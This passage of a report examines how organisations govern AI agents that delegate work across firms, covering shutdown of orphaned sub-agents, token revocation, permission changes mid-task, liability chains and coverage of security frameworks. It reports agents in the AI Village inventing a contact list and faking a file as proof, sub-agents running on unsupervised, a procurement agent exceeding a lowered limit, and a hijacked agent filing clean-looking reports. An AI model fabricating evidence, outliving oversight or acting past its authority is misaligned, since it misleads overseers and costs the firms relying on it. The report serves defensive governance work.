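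| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Logs, permissions or the meanings of words don't match between firms | Each firm for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules and infrastructure | At its own agents, since it can't inspect a partner's or reverse a deal alone |
| No common authority | An agent can't establish who it is dealing with | Each firm for its own agents, and voluntary groups that build shared infrastructure | At its own agents, with nobody to appeal to |

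Reid and colleagues warn that firms can easily misjudge which tier they are in. A company that owns every agent in its invoice system may think it is in the first tier. Once a supplier starts using an agent to send messages to that system, the company no longer governs the whole chain, even if it has changed nothing itself.

Trust can fail badly in the first tier too. In mid-2025 agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by a non-profit, were organising an event. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. The operator could at least act alone, and after months of similar trouble it banned the agent that had invented the list.

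A common remedy is to use different models, so that one can catch another's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure measures shared errors, but the value of mixing models is still a judgement. The AI Village agents already ran on models from different companies.

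Two firms can use the same message format and still disagree about what "authorised" means. Reid and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, thinks an attacker could exploit such disagreements. Each firm's logs also cover only its own part of the chain. A shared log in which each firm signs its own entries would help investigators join the records, though a signed entry can still be false.

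In the third tier, even counting the parties is difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. One person may therefore control all the agents that gave a supplier's agent hundreds of good reviews. Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A firm can either give its own agent a very narrow job or join a voluntary identity scheme, although no widely trusted body yet issues identities to agents.

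### Agents that outlive their supervisor

An orchestrator can crash or be shut down while its sub-agents are still working. Unless the software passes the stop signal on, these orphaned agents keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator shut down its sub-agents when it stops, and that every sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. They also suggest limiting how many sub-agents can run at once and how many resources they can use.

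A token's time limit has to be short compared with the time the harm takes. Suppose the finance manager hears of a fraud and stops the assistant while the payment agent still has 20 orders to pay, at one a minute. If the payment agent holds a bearer token that covers the whole account and is valid for another 30 minutes, it will finish all 20. If it needs a new token from the server for each payment, it can make at most the one payment it already has a token for.

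Shutdown is harder to enforce across organisations. The customer's assistant can send a stop request to a supplier's agent, but the supplier decides whether to obey it and whether to pass it on to sub-agents the customer does not know about. Agreed rules could require the supplier to do both, but only under a common authority.

### Permission changes during a task

Sometimes the supervisor is still running but its authority has changed. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that takes a few days, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller has a valid order, and the buyer's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

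Reid and colleagues conclude that a permission change has to interrupt a task already under way. They cite OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which, much like Tallam, recommends rechecking the agent's authority at every privileged action. That would have blocked the purchase, but it might not have stopped the agent from offering the seller $15,000 the day before if the company's software didn't count an offer as a privileged action. Pausing the agent as soon as the limit changes would prevent the offer too, but then someone has to decide what to do with half-finished work.

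Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that the response to a failure should depend on whether the work can be undone. If a reversible part of a task fails, the system can give it to another agent automatically. If the failed part is irreversible and important, the system should stop at once or ask a person. A payment to a new account is an example of the second case.

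### Who answers for a delegated task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegation divides up work and also transfers authority (permission to act), responsibility (the duty to do the task) and accountability (having to answer for the result).

Suppose A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the task to C. A has no contract with C and may be unable to monitor it, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their contract, and B claims from C under theirs. B can't avoid liability by blaming C. This fits Christianson's view of trust fairly well, because A never has to trust C, though it does have to trust B's ability to check C.

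In a long chain, the person at the top can't audit every agent below. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", predefined points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) raises a problem for any plan to hold agents accountable. A human operator takes care partly because a bad decision could affect their own future. When an AI agent makes a bad decision, the people and organisations around it bear the consequences, while the process that chose the action loses nothing. An agent that "accepts liability" can therefore only commit the company behind it.

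Tomašev and colleagues partly deal with this by having whoever takes on a task deposit money in advance, but a deposit covers losses only up to its amount. In the earlier example, a $5,000 deposit from the supplier would have covered less than 3% of the $196,000 lost to twenty false invoices.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal that covers Australian defence, would narrow an agent's authority with each delegation but keep a named officer accountable for the whole chain unless someone formally records a transfer. One risk it lists is that an agent in a swarm keeps acting after its orchestrator is lost. Naming an officer settles who answers for that agent but doesn't stop the agent. Holding the officer accountable can also be unfair, since they may have had no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb the blame.

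Surapani and colleagues offer a more practical test. People should be able to trace each important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably allowed all three.

### Official guidance and its coverage

The US standards agency NIST is still at an early stage in its work on agent security. It published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. A month later, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists mostly of questions. These include how a system should handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, how an organisation should revoke an agent's keys,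 and how it can tie an action to a person's approval so that nobody can later deny it.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's page for the planned project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description as a later step. The aim is a practice guide based on working examples, which could eventually provide the kind of evidence that most advice in this area lacks.

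Booth and colleagues will leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their first project. They chose to start inside companies, where an organisation has more control over its agents and can see more of what they do. This order is reasonable, but it postpones the hardest problem, and a firm whose suppliers already use agents will need a different risk analysis.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how well existing guidance covers such threats. Their paper is a small group's reply to NIST's request, not a review by NIST. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, had a certified specialist review them, and organised the results into 193 threats in nine categories. They then scored 16 security frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

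Guidance from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first, with 65.3% coverage, but Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that no framework covers the majority of any category. These results are compatible if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the researchers' minimum of 2. A framework that addressed no threats would still score 33%, and OWASP's guidance would be only about 48% of the way up the scale.

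Non-determinism, the tendency of agents to behave differently on repeated runs, was the weakest category, averaging 1.23 across all the frameworks. Data leakage was the next weakest, at 1.34. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

These scores are expert judgements, so different reviewers might choose other threats or give other scores. The scores also treat all 193 threats equally, although a payments firm will care far more about some than others. They measure what a document discusses, so a firm can't infer from them how much following that document would reduce its losses.

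The list of threats is still useful. One entry describes an approval screen that shows what the first agent intends but hides the payment a later agent will make. Another describes requests that go through automatically if nobody answers in time, which lets an attacker wait until the approver is away. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing unanswered requests by default, which any company can do without its suppliers' help.

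### When a supplier's agent sends a false account number

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent of a supplier that has a contract with the customer. The agent sends an invoice for goods the customer ordered, but with the attacker's account number, and the customer's agents pay $9,800. The table applies the two most complete frameworks to this case.

| Question | Reid and colleagues, with agreed rules | Reid and colleagues, with no common authority | Tomašev and colleagues |
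|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice? | Each firm for its own agents, helped by shared monitoring | Each firm alone, with the customer treating the supplier's agent as untrusted | The supplier for its subcontractors, and the customer for the supplier's work |
| Who must revoke? | Each firm for its own agents | Each firm for its own agents, with no reliable way to warn everyone else | Automatic systems that cancel tokens along the whole chain |
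| Who must notify? | Any participant that has an incident, if the rules require it | Whoever volunteers | Whoever runs an agreed incident procedure |
| Who bears the loss? | Whoever the agreement names | No agreed answer | The supplier, which can then claim from a subcontractor at fault |

The supplier is probably best placed to notice the hijacking first, because it can compare what its agent sent with its own billing records. But if the hijacked agent also writes and signs the reports to the customer, those reports will show nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues would have a third party certify the supplier's monitoring. Certification is good evidence that the monitoring worked when it was inspected, but much weaker evidence that it was still working at the time of the attack.

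Revocation involves a more difficult tradeoff. The customer can block the supplier's agent and stop its own payment agent, but it can't cancel credentials that the supplier issued. Tomašev and colleagues want tokens to stop working along the entire chain as soon as an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. That would be much faster than ConnectWise's two-day delay. But they also expect attacks that use false complaints against a competitor, and such complaints could trigger the cut-off and shut out an honest supplier. Automatically pausing new payments, while leaving full revocation to a person, would limit the damage both from acting too late and from cutting off a supplier by mistake.

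Reid and colleagues recommend that agreed rules make incident reporting compulsory, which would have helped in some of the older frauds, where a firm recognised a false email and told nobody else. They also suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. At Don Hinds Ford, that period would have needed to be at least eight days to cover the time between the first payment and the phone call that exposed the fraud.

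The frameworks differ most from current practice on who bears the loss. Under the contracts that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the customer could recover its money from the supplier, whose agent caused the harm. US courts have usually left such losses with a payer that failed to check new bank details. Reid and colleagues leave the legal question to lawyers and regulators, but expect agreed rules to allocate liability in advance. A customer that wants its supplier to cover losses caused by the supplier's compromised agent should therefore put this in the contract before the agents connect. In return, the supplier could reasonably ask the customer to confirm any new account number by phone.
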